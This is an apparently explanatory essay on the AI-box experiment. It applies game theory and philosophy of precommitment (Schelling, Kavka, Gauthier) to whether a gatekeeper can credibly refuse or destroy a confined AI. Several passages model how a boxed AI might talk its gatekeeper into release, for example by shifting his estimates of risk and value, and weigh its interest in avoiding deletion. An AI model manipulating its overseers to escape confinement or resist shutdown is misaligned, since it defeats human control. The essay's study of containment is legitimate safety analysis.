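# Promising to refuse or destroy an AI: when a gatekeeper's precommitment holds and when it fails

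## What does a gatekeeper promise, and where does the idea come from?

An AI box confines an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, usually text on a screen. The gatekeeper is the person who reads the text and can release the AI, keep it confined, or destroy it. The box lets the AI's makers get some use out of a system that nobody yet trusts, by questioning it and studying its answers.

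The human gatekeeper is also the weak point. An AI that cannot get through the hardware may still talk the gatekeeper into opening the box, and a cleverer AI is likely to be better at this. One proposed defence is for the gatekeeper to decide before the conversation starts. He can promise to refuse every request for release, whatever the AI says, or he can promise to delete the AI, either immediately or when it first tries to persuade him. However, he can still change his mind once the conversation is under way.

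### The game of 2002

The question in its usual form comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2002 was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He later wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he had heard too many times the suggestion that people build an AI and simply keep it isolated in the computer. He presented the disagreement as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to a mailing list. The first speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers, so that the AI stays inside until it has convinced them that it is safe. The second replies that a transhuman AI, meaning one more intelligent than any person, would convince them whether or not it was safe. The first doesn't see how, since "I can always just say no." The second answers that the AI would make him want to say yes.

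The first speaker starts by describing programmers who would open the box once the AI had convinced them, but later claims to be a gatekeeper whom nothing could convince. The promise to refuse comes from this second position, which is the one Yudkowsky offered to test.

In the AI-box game, one person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays him a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20, and both men let him out. Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky afterwards published a fuller protocol for further games, and players have continued to use it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later gatekeeper's account, opens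 with a summary of much the same rules.

The AI player may offer the gatekeeper anything inside the story, but may not use real-world inducements, such as offering him a hundred dollars after the game or sending someone to threaten him. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count, and neither does getting him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

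The gatekeeper must stay and talk until the minimum time is up, but he may resist however he likes, whether by logic, illogic, flat refusal, or dropping out of character. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, he is invited to resolve to believe anything, "as strongly as you like, as far in advance as you like", so the rules allow a promise to refuse. He also decides any dispute about the protocol, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper reports the release. When a member of the list objected that the AI player might lie about following the rules, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied that the AI player could not break them without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting such consent would itself show something.

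The gatekeeper has sole power over the release, and during the game he may not consult friends or insist that the AI address a committee. He also may not threaten to destroy the AI's hardware if it tries to argue for its freedom, at least until the minimum time has passed. This rule makes sense for a game about persuasion, which would otherwise end almost immediately, but it means that the 2002 game could test only the promise to refuse.

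It is hard to know how firmly the first gatekeepers had resolved to refuse, because the players agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal evidence. Two days after the announcement, Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, questioned the gatekeepers' statements that they were firmly committed. He asked what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and publish the transcript, because onlookers would find a change of mind more impressive if they had first seen how convinced the gatekeeper was. Public questioning would presumably also make giving in more embarrassing for the gatekeeper, though Finney did not propose it for that reason.

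### The variant of 2013

Eleven years later Yudkowsky proposed a version that is harder for the AI. *AI box* (2013), a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes his comment as its starting point. Instead of having two hours, the AI player loses as soon as the gatekeeper types "AI DESTROYED", and the gatekeeper has told his friends that he will type it as soon as the game starts. The AI player may prepare a single sentence and send it the instant the game opens. The gatekeeper can't type anything before then, so at least one line reaches the screen. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but he thought he had a decent chance of winning it against a gatekeeper who believed he could keep a superhuman AI in a box, if someone offered stakes large enough to make Yudkowsky play again.

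The 2013 variant reverses the 2002 rule that the gatekeeper could not destroy the AI for arguing. He can now destroy it for no reason, and he has announced that he will. The AI player therefore has to persuade him to put off typing two words before trying to win release, and a gatekeeper who reads the sentence and hesitates has already broken his promise a little. One participant in the thread remarked that the gatekeeper had "publically precommitted" to blowing the AI up. That is true in the sense that some people know what he said he would do, but his friends cannot make him do it, so the announcement binds him rather weakly.

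In September of the same year, Tuxedage (2013), a forum member who had played both sides of the original game, published advice for each side in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. His first advice to gatekeepers, who he thought hardly needed any because they should win by default, was to precommit to keeping the AI in whatever happens in the game. Much of the rest was meant to help them keep that commitment. They should remember that they can always drop out of character, and they should keep repeating to themselves that they must not lose.

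Tuxedage also advised gatekeepers never to play against a friend. A friend knows more about the gatekeeper and can fit his arguments to him, and the gatekeeper will feel more for a friend than for a stranger. Tuxedage believed as well that a good AI player would put the friendship itself at risk, and he refused to play people he knew. (The friends here are opponents. In Yudkowsky's variant they are witnesses to a promise, which is a different matter.)

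How hard it is to keep a promise to refuse depends partly on how much the gatekeeper has to listen. Tuxedage complained that under Yudkowsky's rules a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading it, or look at Facebook while the AI player worked. His own stricter ruleset bans both. A commenter on another player's report, *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, described an easy way to keep the promise. He would precommit to answering every offer by saying that it might well be so, but he would not let the AI out either way. If one can do that properly, he wrote, the game is "basically being bored for two hours." He may be right, but the dispute is over whether a gatekeeper can do that properly.

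### Precommitment and the mast

Tuxedage and the commenter recommend a precommitment, a step that a person takes now to fix a later choice or make the alternatives less attractive. The idea has a long history, and the standard illustration comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) knows that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it and survive. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he tells his men to tie him upright to the mast with a bond he cannot break. If he begs them to free him, his order is to "bind me more tightly still." He also stops their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he signals for release, and the crew tie him tighter and row on.

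The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on this story. The philosopher Verbeek states Elster's definition in terms of sets. Let *A* be the set of options a person will have later if she does nothing now, and *B* the set she will have if she performs some act now. The act commits her only if *B* is a proper subset of *A*, meaning that every option in *B* is also in *A* and at least one option in *A* is missing from *B*. For Ulysses, *A* contains sailing past the Sirens and going to them. If he has himself tied up, his options are *B*, which contains only sailing past.

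Elster asks so much because he holds that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when offered both. On this view, nobody can choose against her own preference, so a Ulysses who has come to prefer the Sirens will go to them, however firmly he resolved not to, unless something physically stops him.

By this standard a bare promise to refuse does not commit the gatekeeper to anything, because he can still release the AI, keep it or destroy it, just as he could before. If the promise has any effect, it must be on what he will want when the time comes, for instance because he would be ashamed to break his word. This is why the broader definition above includes steps that only make a choice less attractive. It is also why the argument of 2002 applies to such a promise. Yudkowsky's second speaker claimed that the AI would change what the gatekeeper wanted, not that it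 would force him to act, and a promise that works only through what he wants is vulnerable to that kind of influence.

Ulysses also had a crew. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew know whether to trust the captain who gave the order or the same captain now begging them to disregard it. Homer makes the choice fairly easy for them, since the order covers this very case and the men cannot hear the song. The gatekeeper in the AI-box game has no crew, so he must remember the order, judge whether it still applies, and carry it out himself, all while listening to the AI he has resolved to ignore.

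### Two promises and two jobs

A gatekeeper who promises to refuse breaks his promise only by releasing the AI, so he keeps it even while he hesitates. But he has to keep it for as long as the AI exists and can talk to him, which is two hours in the game and might be years in a real project. A gatekeeper who promises to destroy the AI at once breaks his promise simply by waiting, but he needs to find the resolve only once, because afterward there is no AI left to argue with. He also loses the use of the AI, whereas a gatekeeper who merely refuses can go on asking it questions.

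A promise can also serve two separate purposes. It can keep the gatekeeper from giving way later, and it can deter the AI from trying to persuade him at all. Elster (2000) points out in *Ulysses Unbound* that people may precommit themselves against anger, and may also precommit themselves to anger in order to get their way. Precommitting against anger is a way to control oneself, whereas a man who makes sure he will lose his temper is influencing other people, who will now think twice about crossing him. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates strategic from nonstrategic precommitment and discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision made to forestall hot decisions later. That claim fits a promise meant to bind the gatekeeper himself, but it has little to do with deterrence, which depends on what the AI expects.

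Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't go to the Sirens. The ropes held him, but they didn't deter the Sirens from singing, because the Sirens lost nothing by his being tied up.

A gatekeeper who promises to refuse is in the same position. Even if he is sure he will keep his word, the AI loses nothing by arguing and may gain a great deal if he is less firm than he thinks. The promise in the 2013 variant deters the AI no better. The gatekeeper has said he will destroy the AI whatever it does, so it cannot save itself by staying silent and may as well use its one sentence. To give the AI a reason to stay silent, he has to promise to destroy it if it argues for release and spare it if it does not, and the AI has to expect him to keep that promise.

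## When is a threat to destroy the AI credible?

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a declaration that, if the other party misbehaves, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A warning only tells the other party what one would want to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would be glad to call them, but if he says that he will shoot, he is probably making a threat.

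Someone who makes a threat doesn't want to carry it out, either when he makes it or after it fails. He may well want to bind himself to carrying it out, though, because he never has to act on a threat that works. But the other party can see this too. If a man says he will blow you both up unless you close the window, you know he won't, unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

The threat need not hurt the AI more than it hurts the gatekeeper. Schelling held this view, and the political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues for it too in *National Security Strategy* (2014). A driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it. In Schelling's view, a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. An AI might reasonably doubt that a gatekeeper would delete a system that took years and a fortune to build just for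 typing one sentence in favour of its own release.

### Solving the game from the end

One can model the encounter as a game with two moves. The AI moves first. It either complies, answering questions without bringing up its confinement, or tries to persuade the gatekeeper to release it. If it complies, the game ends and the gatekeeper keeps a useful machine. If it tries to persuade him, he can either destroy it or keep talking to it and risk giving in.

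The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction. One starts with the last choice, works out what the person making it would prefer at that point, and treats that as settled when considering the choice before it. The AI tries to persuade the gatekeeper if it foresees that he would rather keep talking than destroy it, and complies if it foresees the opposite. His earlier threat makes no difference unless making it changed what he will prefer.

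A more lenient test is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. Suppose a gatekeeper plans to destroy the AI if it argues, though he would rather keep talking, and the AI plans to comply. The AI can't gain by arguing, because the gatekeeper's plan is to destroy it if it does. The gatekeeper can't gain by changing his plan, because the AI complies and he never has to carry out the threat. The two plans therefore pass the test, even though the gatekeeper would not in fact destroy the AI if it argued.

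In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, subgame perfection, to eliminate equilibria of this kind. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward. The players' plans must be in equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. After the AI has tried to persuade the gatekeeper, the only choice left is the gatekeeper's, so his plan must be the one he would prefer at that point. A threat he would rather not carry out therefore fails the test.

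### What the gatekeeper would prefer

Let *V* be the value to the gatekeeper of still having the AI, *L* the loss if he ends up releasing it, and *q* his estimate of the chance that he will. Destroying the AI is worth 0 to him and continuing to talk is worth *V* − *Lq*, so he destroys it only if *q* is greater than *V*/*L*.

Suppose that *V* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, so the threshold is 1%. If a gatekeeper thinks he has a 5% chance of giving in, he values further talk at 10 − 50 = −40 and destroys the AI. Another gatekeeper, who puts his own chance at 0.5%, values further talk at 10 − 5 = 5 and continues. Both may have typed the same words at the start of the conversation, but in Schelling's terms the first was giving a warning and the second was making a threat.

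One per cent seems a low threshold, and anyone with ordinary doubts about himself should put *q* above it. But the first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue thought he could always just say no. Someone who believes this puts *q* at about zero and sees deleting the AI as a waste of a good machine. The promise to refuse therefore undermines the promise to destroy, because the surer he is that he will never release the AI, the less reason he has to delete it.

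Robert Rosenthal argued in 1981 that players in games like this one should assign a subjective probability to every later choice and reason backwards from there, as a person deciding alone would. The gatekeeper's case is slightly odd because the later choice he is forecasting is his own.

He also makes the forecast after the AI has spoken. An AI that doesn't win release at once can still survive its attempt if it leaves him with a *q* below *V*/*L*. It can do this by lowering *q*, raising his estimate of *V*, or lowering his estimate of *L*. If he comes to think the AI is worth 50 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. But the attempt may alarm him and raise *q*. He then destroys the AI out of fear, and would have done so without any promise.

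### A forfeit and a larger offer

Slantchev lists three ways to make a threat credible: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A gatekeeper who still has to type the command to destroy the AI himself can try to change his payoffs. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls arriving at the general idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

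*The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him and he wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000, and he shows the seller the contract. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works because at any price above $16,000 the buyer would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase, which is not enough to cover the $5,000 forfeit.

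Suppose the gatekeeper signs a similar contract, under which he loses 20 if the AI tries to persuade him and he does not destroy it. Continuing to talk is then worth *V* − *Lq* − 20. With *V* at 10, this is −10 even if he is certain he will never release the AI. He therefore prefers to destroy it at any *q*, so the threat is credible even from a confident gatekeeper.

If the AI then makes an offer that raises *V* to 50, continuing to talk is worth 50 − 20 − 1,000*q*, which is more than zero whenever *q* is below 3%. The gatekeeper therefore pays his forfeit and keeps talking, even at a *q* of 2%, where he would have destroyed the AI before there was any forfeit or offer. A forfeit of 60 would also fail if the AI's offer raised *V* to 100, because he would then keep talking at any *q* below 4%.

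A forfeit *F* makes the threat credible at every *q* only if *F* is greater than *V*, so any finite forfeit fails against a large enough offer. Schelling's buyer was safe because nothing the seller said was likely to make a $20,000 house worth $200,000 to him. The gatekeeper lacks this protection because people build advanced AI in the hope that it will be enormously valuable, and he can forfeit only what he has. The offer doesn't even have to be honest, because *V* is only his estimate. He could fix *V* beforehand and refuse to revise it, but that would be another resolution, and he set up the forfeit because he did not trust his resolutions.

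Even a large forfeit can be circumvented. The seller in Schelling's example might pay the third party a modest sum to let the buyer off, so the contract binds the buyer only if the third party is unwilling to release him. One can also argue an opponent out of a commitment by showing him that he has misunderstood what he committed himself to. A threat against "trying to persuade" seems vulnerable to this. If the gatekeeper asks the AI whether it is safe and it says yes, it is unclear whether it has tried to persuade him. Schelling advised special care in defining both the act that one threatens against and the response. He also thought that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle or a round number. A rule that any mention of release leads to deletion would be crude, but it would leave less room for argument.

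Once the AI has tried to persuade the gatekeeper, his threat can no longer deter the attempt. Schelling described a stage after a threat has failed but before it is carried out, when both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment. Philosophers disagree about whether carrying out the threat can be rational then. Two states in a quarrel may still fail to cooperate because they want to undo the commitment in different ways. The AI and the gatekeeper would find it easier, because the gatekeeper only has to keep reading.

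### How often destruction must follow

An AI that can't predict the gatekeeper perfectly has to decide whether to seek release based on the probability that it will be destroyed for trying. Suppose compliance is worth 1 to the AI, release 10 and destruction 0, and an unpunished attempt wins release one time in five. The other four times, the AI stays in the box and is as well off as if it had complied. An unpunished attempt is then worth, on average, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8.

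If the gatekeeper destroys the AI after a fraction *d* of attempts, an attempt is worth 2.8 × (1 − *d*) to the AI. The AI does better to comply only if this is less than 1, so the gatekeeper must destroy it after more than 1 − 1/2.8, or about 64%, of attempts.

This is a case of Schelling's general formula for threats. If compliance has a value of 0, unpunished misbehaviour 1 and punishment −*X*, the lowest probability of punishment that deters is 1/(1 + *X*). On this scale, *X* is about 0.56 for destroying the AI, and the formula again gives 64%.

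The required figure is high because the AI has little to lose. Life in the box is worth 1 to it, and release is worth 10. If life in the box were worth 5, an unpunished attempt would be worth 6, and the gatekeeper would need to destroy the AI after only one attempt in six. If compliance were worth nothing, only certain destruction would deter it. That is the AI's position in the 2013 variant, where silence can't save it. Schelling made the same point about massive retaliation, which may deter an enemy only if paired with an implicit promise to spare him if he complies. A gatekeeper may therefore deter an AI more effectively by treating it well when it complies than by making a fiercer threat.

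The two halves of the example are consistent only if the gatekeeper and the AI disagree about how likely he is to give in. The AI thinks that an unpunished attempt succeeds one time in five. If the gatekeeper agreed, his *q* would be 20%, continuing to talk would be worth 10 − 200, and he would delete the AI at once, even without a promise to do so. With *V* at 10 and no forfeit, he keeps talking only if he thinks the chance is below 1%. The AI's best prospect is therefore a gatekeeper who greatly overestimates his ability to resist.

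Schelling gives a reason to threaten something less than certain destruction. Threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size, for example because the other side misunderstood them, and the person who made the threat is then worse off for carrying it out. Suppose that one AI in five argues for release whatever the gatekeeper threatens, and that his *q* is half a percent, so that a compliant AI is worth 10 to him and an AI that argues unpunished is worth 5. If he always destroys an AI that argues, he averages 8. If he destroys it 65% of the time, the threat still deters the other four AIs, and he averages 8.35 because he destroys fewer AIs. Without any threat, every AI would argue and he would average 5.

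To make the smaller threat, the gatekeeper would have to use a lottery, such as a dice roll, and then obey the result. But if the result is to destroy the AI, he faces the same choice between 0 and 5 as before, and he still prefers 5. The lottery reduces his expected loss from making the threat, but it doesn't make the threat more credible.

### Twenty towns

A gatekeeper who expects to guard other AIs later has a further reason to carry out his threat, because they may learn what he did. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, since the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. In the example, the gatekeeper loses 5 by destroying an AI that argues when *q* is half a percent. If this makes every later AI comply, each of them is worth 10 to him instead of 5. He breaks even if there is one later AI and gains overall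 if there are two.

Selten found a difficulty with this reasoning in his chain-store game. In Trockel's retelling, *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986), a chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential rival, and the rivals decide one after another whether to open a shop. In each town, the chain earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if it tolerates the rival and 0 if it fights. The rival earns 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain tolerates it, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights.

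By backward induction, the chain never fights. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will tolerate the rival, and everybody knows this. Fighting in the 19th town therefore can't influence the 20th, so the chain will tolerate the 19th rival too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Yet common sense suggests fighting early. If the chain fought the first seven rivals and this frightened off the next nine, those nine towns alone would bring in 45, whereas tolerating all 20 rivals would bring in only 40.

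*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) traced this result to the assumption that the chain's preferences in each town are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Under that assumption, the next rival still expects the chain to be peaceful, however many others it has fought. A gatekeeper who guarded 20 AIs in succession would have the same problem if all of them knew that he would rather keep talking.

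A little doubt about the firm's preferences is enough to change the outcome. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let the rivals suspect that the firm is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting. A rival earns 0 by staying out. If it enters, it earns *b* if the firm tolerates it and *b* − 1 if the firm fights, where *b* lies between 0 and 1. Tolerating one rival proves that the firm is weak, and every later rival then enters. A weak firm therefore fights as a tough one would while enough rivals remain to make this worthwhile.

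With *n* rounds left, the next rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the firm is tough is greater than *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half and ten rounds remain, this threshold is 1 in 1,024, so the rival stays out even if it thinks the chance is only one in a thousand.

Milgrom and Roberts got much the same result by giving the rivals a slightly different doubt. In their model, the firm never profits from a fight in a single market, but its rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting. They also found that a reputation is worth more when the firm expects to use it more often. They point out that the threat is not credible against a single rival, because the firm would usually do better to share the market once the rival had entered.

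Trockel accepted these models as descriptions of real markets but wanted a solution in which nobody is misinformed about the game. He had the chain choose its response in each town before learning whether the rival has entered. The plan to fight then passes a test much like Selten's. He granted that this makes deterrence no more plausible in a single encounter, but thought it became more plausible as the number of rounds grew. A gatekeeper could imitate the arrangement by sealing his decision in an envelope before he reads anything, though he would also need a way to stop himself from reopening it.

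Repeated encounters can help a gatekeeper if he guards many AIs, they know his record, and they are not certain whether he is firm or weak. He can't demonstrate his firmness to the AI he destroys, so the reputation he earns by destroying it helps him with the next one. If he hesitates, the AI in front of him learns immediately that he is weak.

The gatekeeper could use a milder punishment, such as ending the session, so that the same AI learns from experience. But then the AI can acquire a reputation too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single rival that returns repeatedly and may be the kind that never gives up. The result resembles a game of chicken, in which each side holds out for one more round, hoping the other is about to yield. One of them eventually gives in unless both are the kind that never does.

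### Why one release is different

In both reputation models, a weak chain store starts to give way near the end, when few rivals are left to deter. It can afford this because it loses only a few markets out of many. But a gatekeeper who deters 19 AIs and releases the 20th gains at most 190 from the first 19 and then loses 1,000.

The prospect of release also removes the gatekeeper's reputational motive for carrying out the threat. A weak firm fights a rival, however sensible that rival sounds, because tolerating one would bring in all the rest. A gatekeeper who is about to release an AI permanently expects to guard nothing afterwards, so he has no reputation to protect, like the chain store in the last town.

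Kreps and Wilson show that deterrence can fail when the firm discounts the future. Suppose that fighting costs the firm 1, that each rival it deters is worth *a*, and that it values each round at a fraction *r* of the one before. Even if one fight deterred every later rival, the firm would gain only *ar*/(1 − *r*), which exceeds the cost only if *r* is greater than 1/(*a* + 1). Below that level, a weak firm gives in to the first rival that enters. Rivals know this, so they stay out only if they think the chance that the firm is tough is greater than *b*. If *b* is one half, a suspicion of one in a thousand no longer deters anybody, because rivals would have to think the firm more likely tough than weak. One can also read *r* as the chance of another round, which is zero for a gatekeeper who means to end the series by releasing the AI.

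If the gatekeeper released the AI, he would lose every later encounter, and he could count this as part of the loss. He will do so if he still believes that release would be a disaster. But if the AI has convinced him that it is safe, he will think he no longer has anyone to deter.

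## Is it rational to keep the promise when the moment comes?

Suppose a gatekeeper has promised to destroy the AI if it argues for release, and it argues anyway. If he puts his chance of giving in at half a per cent, the AI is still worth 5 to him on the figures used earlier. Destroying it would lose that value, and it would be too late to prevent the attempt. Even if he was right to make the threat, it doesn't follow that he should carry it out. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to nuclear deterrence.

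### Intending what one would not do

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is the threat to strike back. Its enemy would probably detect a bluff, so the nation has to intend to carry out the threat. If the attack came, striking back would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity.

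Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and defined it by four conditions. The defender probably has to intend harm to innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust offence. The intention would very likely work. The offence and the retaliation would both cause very great harm, with the retaliation at most slightly worse. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

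Kavka drew three paradoxes from this. First, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention deters people whether or not anyone acts on it. Second, a rational and good person can't form such an intention. He can pledge to retaliate, but he knows he will have conclusive reasons not to, so he has only tried to intend it. Third, he therefore ought to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education, until he would rather have revenge than spare the innocent. Kavka added that someone already corrupt enough to retaliate ought not to reform. By the same reasoning, a laboratory might do well to hire a gatekeeper with an unreasonable hatred of machines and not try to change his mind.

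*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises a similar difficulty without an enemy or innocent victims. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and if you succeed, the money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking. But by then you will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you can intend to. The contract rules out hypnotists and arrangements that would give you a reason to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, because reasons for action limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

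A gatekeeper who makes a threat has the same problem if the AI reads people well, since the AI can then detect his intentions as the scanner does. Kavka made an exception for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person has a reason to drink the toxin, and a gatekeeper with the same pride has a reason to delete the AI. This leaves open whether such pride is sensible.

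### Gauthier changes his mind

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, argued similarly that a legitimate threat needs no second justification when the time comes to act on it. Kavka treated whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out as independent questions. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, admired most of Gauthier's paper but agreed with Kavka on this point.

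On Gauthier's early view, a person whose threat has failed looks back at his reasons for making it. He may have judged the threat worth making despite the chance that it would fail. If he still thinks that judgement was sound given what he knew then, he carries out the threat.

Gauthier (1994) gave up this view in *Assure and Threaten*. When a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was not to his advantage. If he carries it out anyway, he disregards what he has just learned, and it is hard to see how that serves his aim of making his life go as well as possible.

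Gauthier replaced the old test with a comparison between how a person's life will go if he keeps the commitment and how it would have gone if he had never made it. If keeping it is at least as good, he keeps it, even if breaking it would now be better still. For example, a farmer's neighbour has helped with his harvest because he sincerely assured her that he would help with hers. He is about to retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him. By this test he should still help her, because without the assurance he would have harvested alone and done worse. It is also rational to drink the toxin, because being rich after a day of illness is better than never having formed the intention. Gauthier knew that some people find this mad, but he thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

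Carrying out a single failed threat normally leaves the gatekeeper worse off than if he had never made it. If the confident gatekeeper had said nothing, the AI would have argued and his payoff would have been 5. If he makes the threat and it fails, deleting the AI gives him 0. On Gauthier's revised view, he should therefore not delete it, and if he is rational and foresees this, he could not have made the threat sincerely.

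A policy of making threats can do better. In the earlier example, one AI in five argues whatever the gatekeeper threatens. He averages 8 if he destroys every AI that argues, and 5 if he threatens none of them. He can therefore carry out the threat and still be better off than if he had never adopted the policy. Gauthier made an exception for what he called apocalyptic threats, which bring utter disaster on the person who carries them out. The policy's benefits could never make up for such a disaster, so no rational policy can include one of these threats.

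In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects both Gauthier's argument for drinking the toxin and the argument that intending to drink it amounts to making oneself a promise. The second criticism is less of a problem for a gatekeeper, because he has made an explicit promise.

### Why deletion is not like retaliation

Kavka's nation gets very little from striking back, whereas a gatekeeper who deletes the AI gets rid of something dangerous. On the earlier figures, this is worth more to him than the machine whenever he puts his chance of giving in above 1%. In that case he has no conclusive reason against deletion, so the last of Kavka's conditions fails. He also hasn't made a threat in Gauthier's sense, which matches Schelling's on this point. A gatekeeper with ordinary doubts about himself can easily intend to delete the AI.

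The puzzle remains for the confident gatekeeper, and also for a doubtful one if the AI has reassured him or persuaded him that deleting it would kill an innocent mind. To both, deletion looks like pure loss, as retaliation does. They are in the toxin drinker's position because they remember good reasons for making the promise but see none for keeping it.

Even so, the gatekeeper has less to fear from keeping his word than the nation has, because the nation would cause a second catastrophe by carrying out its threat. The gatekeeper risks a catastrophe only if he doesn't delete the AI. If he does delete it, he loses at most whatever it was worth. That may be a great deal, but people who have built one AI can usually build another. Gauthier's exception for apocalyptic threats therefore gives him little excuse to break his promise, unless he thinks the deletion itself would be a disaster.

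### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen distinguished three kinds of chooser by how they treat plans. A myopic chooser takes whatever looks best at each moment. A sophisticated one predicts what he will want later and avoids plans he won't carry out. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and fits his later choices to it.

In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen argues that sophistication can be wasteful. A sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay an entrepreneur a small fee for something that, whatever happened, he could have done himself for free. A sophisticated gatekeeper who expects to weaken might likewise pay a guard to hold the key. If he were resolute, he could hold it himself and save the fee.

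It is less clear that a person can become resolute by seeing that resolve would save resources. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the plan must be defensible both when the person makes it and when they act on it. The defence is that coordinating choices over time saves resources the person values at both times. This works for a gatekeeper who still fears release and is only tired of refusing. But once the AI has removed his fear, he no longer sees what the plan protects him from.

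Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation often changes what a person judges best as well as what he wants. A man who has resolved to stop smoking may come to think that one cigarette would do no harm. On Holton's account, his resolution consists of an intention not to smoke and a second intention not to let contrary inclinations deflect him from the first. When the cigarette is in front of him, he can keep his resolution by not reopening the question, without having to win an argument with himself. Holton thinks a settled tendency to do this can be rational.

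The account suits the promise to refuse. A gatekeeper who expected to hear an argument he couldn't answer learns little from the fact that he has now heard one, and he can decline to reopen the question or work out probabilities while the AI is talking. He may have learned something else from the argument, and whether new evidence should release him from the promise is a separate question. The promise to destroy is harder to keep in this way because he has to do something, not just continue refusing.

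Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. If the AI can convince the gatekeeper that release would be best, it can presumably also convince him that this is the time to reconsider. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that having extra reasons for the second intention isn't enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so salient that the extra reasons can't hold out against them. The objection seems more serious for the gatekeeper than for the smoker, because the AI can argue with the gatekeeper about whether to reconsider.

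Suppose the gatekeeper does hold firm. J. J. C. Smart accused some of his fellow utilitarians of rule-worship, meaning that they would keep a rule even when they knew breaking it would do more good. Kavka posed a related dilemma for anyone who hopes to escape the paradoxes by following rules. If the rules require the most useful act whenever the stakes are enormous, the paradoxes return. If they don't, the rules give too little weight to consequences when they matter most.

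McClennen (1993) argued in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that people who treat rules only as maxims, which is all the standard theory of rational choice allows, have to settle for a second-best outcome. They could do better by treating rules as real constraints.

Smart's charge of rule-worship would be fair if the gatekeeper knew that the AI was safe and deleted it to keep his word. But he only believes it is safe, and he formed that belief while talking to the AI. He made the promise because he distrusted beliefs formed this way, so the charge is fair only if he knows better now than he did then.

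### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. Under this theory, a person chooses the policy that would have looked best before he learned which situation he was in, and then follows it. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, a person treats his choice as the output of a procedure that other people may be predicting, and picks the output with the best overall results. Under both theories, he should drink the toxin, because only people who will treat the intention as binding pass the scan and get paid.

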